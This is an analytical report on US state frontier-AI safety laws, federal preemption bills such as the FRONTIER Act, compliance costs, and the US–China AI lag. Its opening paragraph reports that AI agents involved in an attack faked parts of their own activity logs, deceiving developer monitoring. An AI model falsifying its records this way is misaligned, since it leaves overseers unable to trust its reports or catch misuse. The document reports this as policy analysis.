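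In late August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report on the attack. It found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring, but lawyers could argue either way about whether it also showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Officials in New York and Illinois will interpret the same words and don't have to agree with California's, so even laws with identical text can produce different duties.

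Now change the facts so that the intrusion shuts down a hospital's systems and a patient dies. The developer has lost control of a model and caused a death, which clearly counts. If it learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it faces these deadlines:

- **9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March:** if other people are still in imminent danger, a warning to a suitable authority, such as the police. All three laws require this.
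- **9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March:** a report to the new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and another to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Illinois Attorney General.
- **16 March:** a report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

A developer could use one document for all the reports, because each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. The developer would have to submit it to four offices, probably through different forms, and could amend it later. The hard part is working out within three days what the model did, and a company whose software had just killed someone would need to do that anyway.

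The developer might not have to report the incident to New York. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so an unreleased model on computers in California could fall outside it unless the hospital was in New York. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the hospital or the public, and all three exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

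A single federal report could replace most of these filings through deemed compliance, in which a state treats meeting a federal rule as meeting its own. New York, like California, may accept a federal incident rule at least as strict as its own, though it would still require a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. The federal government has no such rule yet.

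### The $600 billion estimate

In the best-known cost figure, Wagener estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. No independent body has produced the figure.

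The smaller of the two parts of Wagener's total is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. He estimated that the federal government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. He then assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

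The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent, or about $660 billion a year, by 2035. He assumed the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent of the gain as it built up.

The problem is in the tax calculation, which uses Penn Wharton's forecast of AI's whole effect on the economy. Wagener labeled the economy with that gain "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a baseline without it. His $561 billion is therefore correct only if state laws would cancel all of AI's contribution to growth until 2035. He claimed less than that, writing that without preemption, AI adoption would "likely slow significantly", pushing most of the benefits beyond the ten-year window.

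Applying Wagener's own assumption about contractors to the whole economy gives a much smaller number. If uniform rules raise adoption by 20 percent, about a sixth of the AI gain depends on them, and a sixth of $561 billion is about $94 billion. This estimate still relies on the 20 percent figure, for which Wagener offered no evidence.

Six months earlier, his CCIA paper *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and $204 billion from taxes. In November he lowered the contract savings because he used a smaller productivity gain, and nearly tripled the tax revenue because he used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. Since these changes in assumptions more than doubled the total, the estimate is weak evidence of what state laws cost.

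Wagener's argument is even less informative about frontier laws. It depends on sellers having to alter their products from state to state, and his example is a firm that has to certify one model for California and another for New York. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require a developer to certify a model or build a separate version for any state.

A study of what developers spend to comply with the three laws would be far more useful, but no government office or academic seems to have published one. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two laws haven't taken effect. Will Rinehart told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the real risk comes from poorly designed state laws, which create a costly patchwork, and he recommended narrow preemption. He objects partly to how the laws are designed, so his argument applies more to some than to others.

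Legislators in California and New York found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. As a rough guess from the texts, most of the new cost should therefore come from the Illinois audit, the fees, and staff to track deadlines. If these came to, say, $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta.

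### Whether small firms bear the cost

Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, argued in a coalition letter that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of inconsistent state rules while "smaller companies and new market entrants cannot". This is plausible for rules on how businesses use AI. A startup that sells hiring software in twenty states needs legal advice on each state's rules, and it has fewer sales than a large firm to cover the cost.

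The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover most AI startups, because most build on a model that someone else trained. Fine-tuning a downloaded model doesn't normally bring a startup under these laws. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. The Illinois wording is a little looser but probably has the same effect.

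The closest thing to a small firm that these laws cover is a company that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has sales below $500 million. Its report on a new model can be short, listing items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It also has to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, follow the whistleblower rules. The fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

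Costs could fall unevenly among the large developers. The price of an audit is largely fixed, so a company with $600 million in revenue may pay nearly as much for one as a company with a hundred times that revenue. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers a "pro rata" share of what the state spends running its law, but neither statute explains what the share is proportional to. If officials divide the cost equally, the smallest of the large developers will pay the largest percentage of their revenue.

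### Future divergence

The industry has a better argument than its bill counts or the CCIA estimate. It can concede that three similar laws are manageable but argue that they won't stay similar. Companies have to plan models and staffing well before they know what a fourth or tenth state will require, and that uncertainty has a cost even if the laws never diverge sharply. Trade groups have also failed to stop some state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut in May 2026 to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, saying it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it.

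The frontier laws already show signs of drift. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, acknowledged that New York had moved closer to California but called some of its provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, a "marked departure". The RAISE Act also lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, so New York could move away from California without another legislative vote.

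State laws have so far become more alike, however. Before its law took effect, New York amended it to resemble California's, and Illinois copied both. SB 53 and SB 315 also stop cities and counties from adding frontier rules, although the RAISE Act has no such clause. None of this binds a future legislature, but it counts against Wagener's prediction that each new law will conflict with another.

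The cost of divergence depends on the kind of law that states pass next. As long as states require only disclosures, audits and reports, a developer can keep meeting the strictest version. Rules about how a model must operate could conflict. For example, one state might require developers to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators could trace an attack, while another might require them to delete the same conversations within a month to protect privacy. A company would then need to know where each user was and run two systems, which is the expense that Wagener described.

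The first test of whether the laws stay aligned will be the California Department of Technology's first annual advice on SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, but the law doesn't mention those of other states. If California's legislature changed the 10^26 threshold and New York and Illinois kept theirs, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

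## Whether state rules would help China or drive developers away

Kwon and Lehane's warning about China combines four claims: state rules slow American developers, Chinese developers escape those rules, Chinese models catch up as a result, and the United States becomes less secure. Chinese developers do mostly escape the rules, and a smaller American lead would do some harm. But the claims that state law noticeably slows American developers and affects the size of their lead are weak.

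### Money and time

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue employs 50 people full-time to comply with state frontier AI laws, at $500,000 each per year. These figures are illustrative, and 50 is probably too many. The team would cost $25 million a year, or 0.125 percent of revenue. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the same team would cost about 5 percent of revenue, which would hurt, but a company that size could manage with far fewer people.

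In a race with China, the delay a state law causes matters more than the money it costs. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If he is right about the lead, a law that delayed every American model by a month would cut it by between a ninth and a sixth.

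The state laws in force or about to take effect don't delay models in that way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and none of them sets a waiting period. The Illinois audit will be annual, regardless of when models are released. Lawyers may take a few days to review the report that accompanies a new model, and a nervous company may take longer. None of the three laws restricts research or training, although in August 2025 OpenAI asked readers to imagine the Space Race with state rules "impeding transistor innovation".

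SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases was more likely to delay releases, because a company unsure what a court would consider unreasonable might have waited.

Even a real delay would probably shorten the American lead less than Sacks's remark suggests. If a law postponed every American release by a week and Chinese developers lost no time, a seven-month lead would shrink by about 3 percent. It would shrink only once, because developers start work on the next model before they release the last one. The lead would keep shrinking only if the law also slowed training or research.

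Chinese developers would probably lose some time too, because they learn from American models after release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. If following American work saves them about six months, and American developers held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might barely change. The article relies on rough estimates, and Chinese developers could use the time to make progress of their own. But the delays it considers are far longer than any state law would cause.

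OpenAI no longer treats delay as a decisive objection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company asked in September 2026 for federal "gates", which would require developers to evaluate whether a model behaves as intended before deploying it. Such a gate could delay a release longer than SB 53 does.

### Whether Chinese developers escape the laws

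SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies. According to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so a Chinese company that does business in California could be covered as easily as an American one.

Few Chinese companies seem to have trained a model that large, however. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI published estimates of the training compute of some AI models. It put three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 4.2 × 10^24, 4.4 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is at least 17 times higher than each of these. The highest Chinese estimate, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was about a seventh of the threshold. These are outside estimates, and Epoch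 labeled some of them speculative, including one that put OpenAI's GPT-5 below the threshold as well.

California's law mostly hasn't applied to Chinese developers, so they haven't needed to defy it. That could change soon, because Z.ai designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it released in late November 2026, and larger models usually take more computation to train.

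If a Chinese company did cross the threshold, California would have trouble making it comply. The fines apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue, and a startup such as Moonshot might not earn that much. Alibaba easily would, since the law counts affiliates' revenue, and its cloud business in the United States has assets a court could seize. A company with no American offices or assets could ignore a judgment, because courts rarely enforce another country's civil penalties.

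Californians could also keep using the company's models. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and American firms run the models for customers. Epoch tested some Chinese models on the servers of Fireworks and Together, two American hosting companies. A host that only runs a model has not trained it, so SB 53 does not require a safety plan from the host.

Lehane was therefore right that the duties fall almost entirely on American companies. Congress could change that without preempting SB 53. It could restrict the hosting or use of foreign models, which a state probably couldn't do.

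### The rules China sets for its own developers

Chinese developers face some rules at home that are stricter than anything in SB 53. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, companies must do both before they launch. The national internet regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical document that guides the assessments, companies should test their models on at least 2,000 questions.

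These rules mainly govern what a chatbot says. They require content to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit discrimination, false information and material that undermines state power. They don't cover research or models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model and publish it abroad without going through the process.

On catastrophic risk, China has relied more on guidance. A national standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that covers weapons misuse and loss of control. Z.ai, then known in English as Zhipu AI, signed the same voluntary commitments in Seoul as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those commitments have not produced strong safeguards against hacking. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest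 model, did not refuse to develop cyberattacks during tests by the British and American governments.

Chinese developers have regulatory costs too, and a public launch probably takes more government paperwork in China than in California. But Chinese companies have no binding duty comparable to SB 53's requirement to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, so on that subject the developers opposing state bills have a fair complaint of unequal treatment.

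### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap is measured between release dates, so a seven-month lag means that a Chinese model matches the best American model from seven months earlier.

The 2026 estimates mostly fall within that range, though several compare open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison is a reasonable stand-in because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it doesn't measure closed Chinese models and includes any strong open models from other countries.

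| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, broad set of tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
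| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier depend a good deal on the test. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on narrow hacking tasks the model matched a closed model released five months earlier. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

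By some measures, the gap between American and Chinese AI models looks almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the two countries' top models were 2.7 percent apart. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that on its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and beat newer American models on one kind of coding.

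A week later, the joint British and American test produced very different results for Kimi K3. The testers gave it 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A small gap in average scores, or a high ranking from users, can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that matter for national security.

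By November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said it could reach nine months. The article reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change in the index's methods had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

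### Chips and copying

The largest American advantage is in chips. ChinaTalk relayed an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead, 6.5 months, by copying from American models.

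This kind of copying is called distillation. One developer prompts another's model and trains its own on the answers, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. Distillation is often legitimate, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells tools for it. But Anthropic complained that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September 2026 it had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges.

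Researchers disagree about how much training on American models' output has helped Chinese developers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it is useful early on but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed and notes that nobody knows how much copying went undetected. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. If the skeptics are right, the estimate of 6.5 months is too high, and a delay to American releases would set Chinese developers back less than ChinaTalk supposed. Either way, copying mainly helps a developer keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a company with less computing power could overtake the leaders only by improving its own algorithms and data faster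 than they do.

Events in late 2026 suggest that access to chips and the copying of American models both matter to Chinese AI development. On 19 November the Commerce Department began to require licenses for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access completely. Z.ai had missed its planned November release, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Unnamed sources are weak evidence on exact dates, and a company short of chips has reasons to complain. But the delays they described run to months and came from a federal rule and the developers'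 own defenses.

No study isolates the effect of state law on the gap, and it would be hard to design one. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and applies to all the large American developers at once, which leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Chip rules and defenses against copying changed in the same year, and a single strong release can move the estimated gap by months. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, which is consistent with the companies' prediction, but developers had trained and released most of the models in that comparison before the law could have affected them much. Epoch's open-weight comparison moved the other way, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

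### Leaving California and holding models back

The prediction that developers would leave is easier to check. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have cited SB 53 as the reason for leaving California, withholding a model from the state or cutting investment there. Epoch's table lists new models released in the first four months after the law took effect by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all headquartered in California. Nothing suggests that any of these releases excluded Californians.

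This is only modest evidence that the law does no harm. A company can slow its hiring or build its next office elsewhere without announcing why. AI spending was also growing so fast everywhere that a small loss to California would have been almost impossible to detect. In February 2026 Scott Wiener, the law's author, said it was too soon to judge whether it was effective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In November, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still described California as making choices about how to implement the law.

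Wiener had written in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that whenever California passes a law to protect the public, such as its data privacy law, people predict an exodus and are always wrong. He gave no figures, and "always" is too strong because some companies do leave. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, and called a California law on schools and students' gender identity the final straw. Although Musk was willing to move a company over a state law, he supported SB 1047 six weeks later.

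Moving also gains a developer very little, as Wiener had argued about SB 1047. To avoid the state rules from January 2027, a developer would have to give up its customers in New York and Illinois as well as California.

The companies' best example is Europe. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama model in the European Union, and it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. It followed through that September with a license that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions, giving up a market of about 450 million people. This may also have helped China a little, because Alibaba published its own open multimodal models, Qwen2-VL, at about the same time, and Europeans were free to use them.

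Meta's dispute was mostly about data protection, though, not AI safety law. Irish regulators had asked it in June to stop its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta did not exclude Britain, whose data protection law is nearly the same, so the regulators' behavior probably mattered more to it than the wording of the law. Meta's case is a good argument against vague rules that leave a company guessing what officials will accept, and SB 1047's standard of reasonable care was somewhat vague in this way. SB 53 is much more predictable, and it doesn't limit what data a company can train on. It would also be odd for Meta to withhold a model from California, where much of its staff works.

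Companies hold models back for their own reasons. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, and the author adds about two months to the estimated American lead to account for this.

### Theft and weak safeguards

According to AISI, a narrower gap gives people who defend computer networks less time to prepare before an open-weight model can carry out the same attacks as the best closed ones. In October 2026, when the gap was six or seven months, researchers at Epoch showed that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could already turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

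American developers could lose their lead much faster through theft than through state paperwork requirements. If Chinese intelligence copied the weights of an unreleased American model, China would immediately have that model's abilities, however far behind it had been. It would not gain the ability to train the next model, and it would still need chips, which it is short of, to run the stolen one. The copy would also lack the monitoring that American developers use to catch misuse.

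Safety problems can also slow American developers directly, as when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. Nobody has reported a state law delaying an American developer for as long.

State safety laws can help prevent foreign theft of AI models, but only modestly. SB 53 requires large developers' safety plans to cover how they secure the weights of unreleased models, though a determined foreign intelligence service might still steal them.

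SB 1047 would have done more than SB 53 about model theft by requiring developers to guard against it before training began and to report every case to the state. SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly, so if China copied an American company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell California.

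## What a federal law should do to state laws

Google asked for a national framework in March 2025. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, 26 state attorneys general and the sponsors of the main House bill all wanted Congress to regulate frontier models. They disagreed about what should happen to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 once Congress acted, and about whether other states should pass similar laws in the meantime.

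Federal proposals since 2025 have taken four approaches to state law:

- a ban without a federal rule, as in the 2025 moratorium;
- a temporary freeze, under which federal duties apply and states get their power back after a fixed period unless Congress extends it;
- a ceiling limited to named subjects, under which states lose those subjects for good and keep the rest;
- a floor, which leaves stricter state laws standing.

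### Utah's HB 286

The effect of each approach is easiest to see on a single bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286 in Utah in 2026. It used the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it had four main parts:

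- Large developers would publish a safety plan.
- They would also publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.
- They would report safety incidents to a state AI office within 15 days.
- Whistleblowers would gain a right to sue.

HB 286 was about as mild as SB 53, and it didn't require audits. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reported that Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it, which is consistent with the bill dying there, since sponsors often withdraw bills they can't pass.

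The letter had no legal force. Its influence came from party loyalty in a Republican legislature, and by calling the bill unfixable, the White House ruled out a compromise over amendments. The evidence that the letter decided the outcome is mostly its timing, but it is hard to find another reason why a bill with unanimous committee support failed so quickly. Utah was left with no state or federal rule on frontier models, as it would have been under the moratorium. Opposing the White House on this issue did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

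### The White House framework

Republicans tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 20 March 2026, five weeks after the Utah letter, the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The framework set out aims for Congress, so any estimate of its effect on Utah is partly guesswork. It was probably closest to a ceiling with light federal duties. Trump had told his advisers in December to leave state child-safety laws alone, which suggests Fiefia's child protection plan would have survived. The safety plan and incident reports probably would not have, given what the White House had just written about them.

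The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, praised the framework's emphasis on American leadership and warned that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported.

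### The three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Section 121 would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have left generally applicable laws and common-law remedies in place, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call reported that it would not have covered laws on how people use or deploy AI.

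Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, ten times its current yearly budget. Unless Congress renewed them, the federal duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired together, returning power to the states.

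Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Federal versions would have replaced Utah's safety plan and incident reports, and probably its whistleblower provision too, because the draft had one of its own. Utah's child protection plan would probably have survived, since it concerns a chatbot that people already use.

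The line between developing and deploying a model is hard to draw, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* noted. Trahan's office counted part of a California law on watermarking AI content as a rule on development, although watermarks appear on a deployed model's output. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that a child protection plan regulates development if the plan requires changes to how the company trains a model.

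The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that "[a] national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," which in his view the draft did not do.

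OpenAI was the most supportive of the developers, and Lehane called the draft a productive step in July. Anthropic held out for its own stricter framework, which would let the government block models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described CAISI's role under the draft as writing voluntary standards and guidelines, which falls well short of a power to block models.

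Google's and Meta's submissions of March 2025 predate the draft, so how well the draft matches them has to be inferred. Google would have got the uniform rules it wanted, but with compulsory audits and disclosures. Meta's gain would have depended on how strictly the federal duties treated open releases.

In a letter dated 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the freeze. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They are fewer than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the letter is better evidence that opposition existed in many states than that it was common among legislators. Their prediction is reasonable, because a company that wanted to avoid an ordinary consumer law could claim that the law really regulated development, and a state might settle to avoid years in court.

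### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill gives developers duties that grow with their size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
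|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety plan, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing review by a licensed outside organization, which judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

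The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would not have to go to court first, and a judge could overturn a final order only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. This power is much stronger than the one in Anthropic's leaked October draft.

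Some of these duties would improve on the state laws. The summary defines critical safety incidents to include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. A developer would therefore have to report a foreign government's theft of its best model, which SB 53 doesn't require, and probably an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

In return, states would lose three subjects. Under Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state or locality could "adopt or enforce" a rule if it "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". Those areas are disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the section has no expiry date. The savings clauses in Section 9(c) protect four kinds of state law:

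- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- rules on how deployers and users employ AI, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" over how they build, test or release models;
- laws that protect minors, including rules on age verification and parental controls;
- rules on what state governments themselves buy and use.

HB 286 would lose its requirements for a safety plan and incident reports. The child protection plan would survive under the clause on minors. Whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive, because a ban on punishing employees doesn't regulate developer disclosure, audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary lists no federal whistleblower protection, so the state law would fill a gap.

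The word "new" in Section 9(b) is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53 but Utah could not pass a copy of it. It could also mean obligations that differ from the federal ones, which would let a state copy the federal duties and enforce them itself. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at the three existing state laws, so the sponsors clearly meant to displace them. But a judge would start from the text, which gives both the companies and the states an argument.

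Section 9(b) would also block some state requirements that the FRONTIER Act doesn't replace with federal ones. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue has spent $800 million on AI development and trains a frontier model. Utah's HB 286 would make it publish a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, but Section 9(b) would still stop Utah from requiring a plan. The section also defines a developer as anyone who trains an AI model of any size, and its clause on incident reporting covers incidents "involving an AI model". A state therefore couldn't require incident reports from the maker of a small model that designs proteins, even though the federal reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly about small, specialized models like this one.

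The bill would let the new federal office narrow the law's coverage by raising the size thresholds, but lowering them would require an act of Congress.

In other respects Section 9(b) preempts surprisingly little. Its three subjects, disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, are all ways of informing or checking. A state law that banned unreasonably risky releases, as SB 1047 would have done, does not plainly fall under any of them. The section would thus displace the transparency laws that most developers have accepted and might leave room for the kind of law they fought in 2024. A court could still find that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme, particularly since Congress would have given the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend models. OpenAI's blueprint, which preempts by risk, would not leave this gap.

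The bill also has the timing gap that critics saw in OpenAI's blueprint. The new federal office would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of safety plans and on licensing reviewers, but Section 9 does not delay preemption until the rules exist. Adding a sentence that postpones Section 9 until the federal duties take effect would fix this.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though a federal suit over the same violation would take priority. Utah, for example, could then enforce the federal rules even if the federal government didn't. But the bill would shield licensed reviewers from most state lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, with an exception for willful misconduct.

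Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". It largely would for the three named subjects. CCIA, which had made the patchwork argument more loudly than anyone, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill on 28 July. OpenAI did not name the bill when it called in September for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned, but the bill included its main demands, which were audits, incident reports and published safety plans. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

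### The rewrite as a floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill. The new version replaced the July clause with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

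A federal floor would leave most of HB 286 in force. The July bill has no counterpart to the child protection plan or the whistleblower suits. The safety plan requirement would still apply to the company with $600 million in revenue. The 15-day limit on incident reports would stay in force only if the federal deadline were longer.

| Proposal | Type | Safety plan | Incident reports | Child protection plan | Whistleblower suits |
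|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ban without a federal rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ceiling with light duties | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Probably kept | Unclear |
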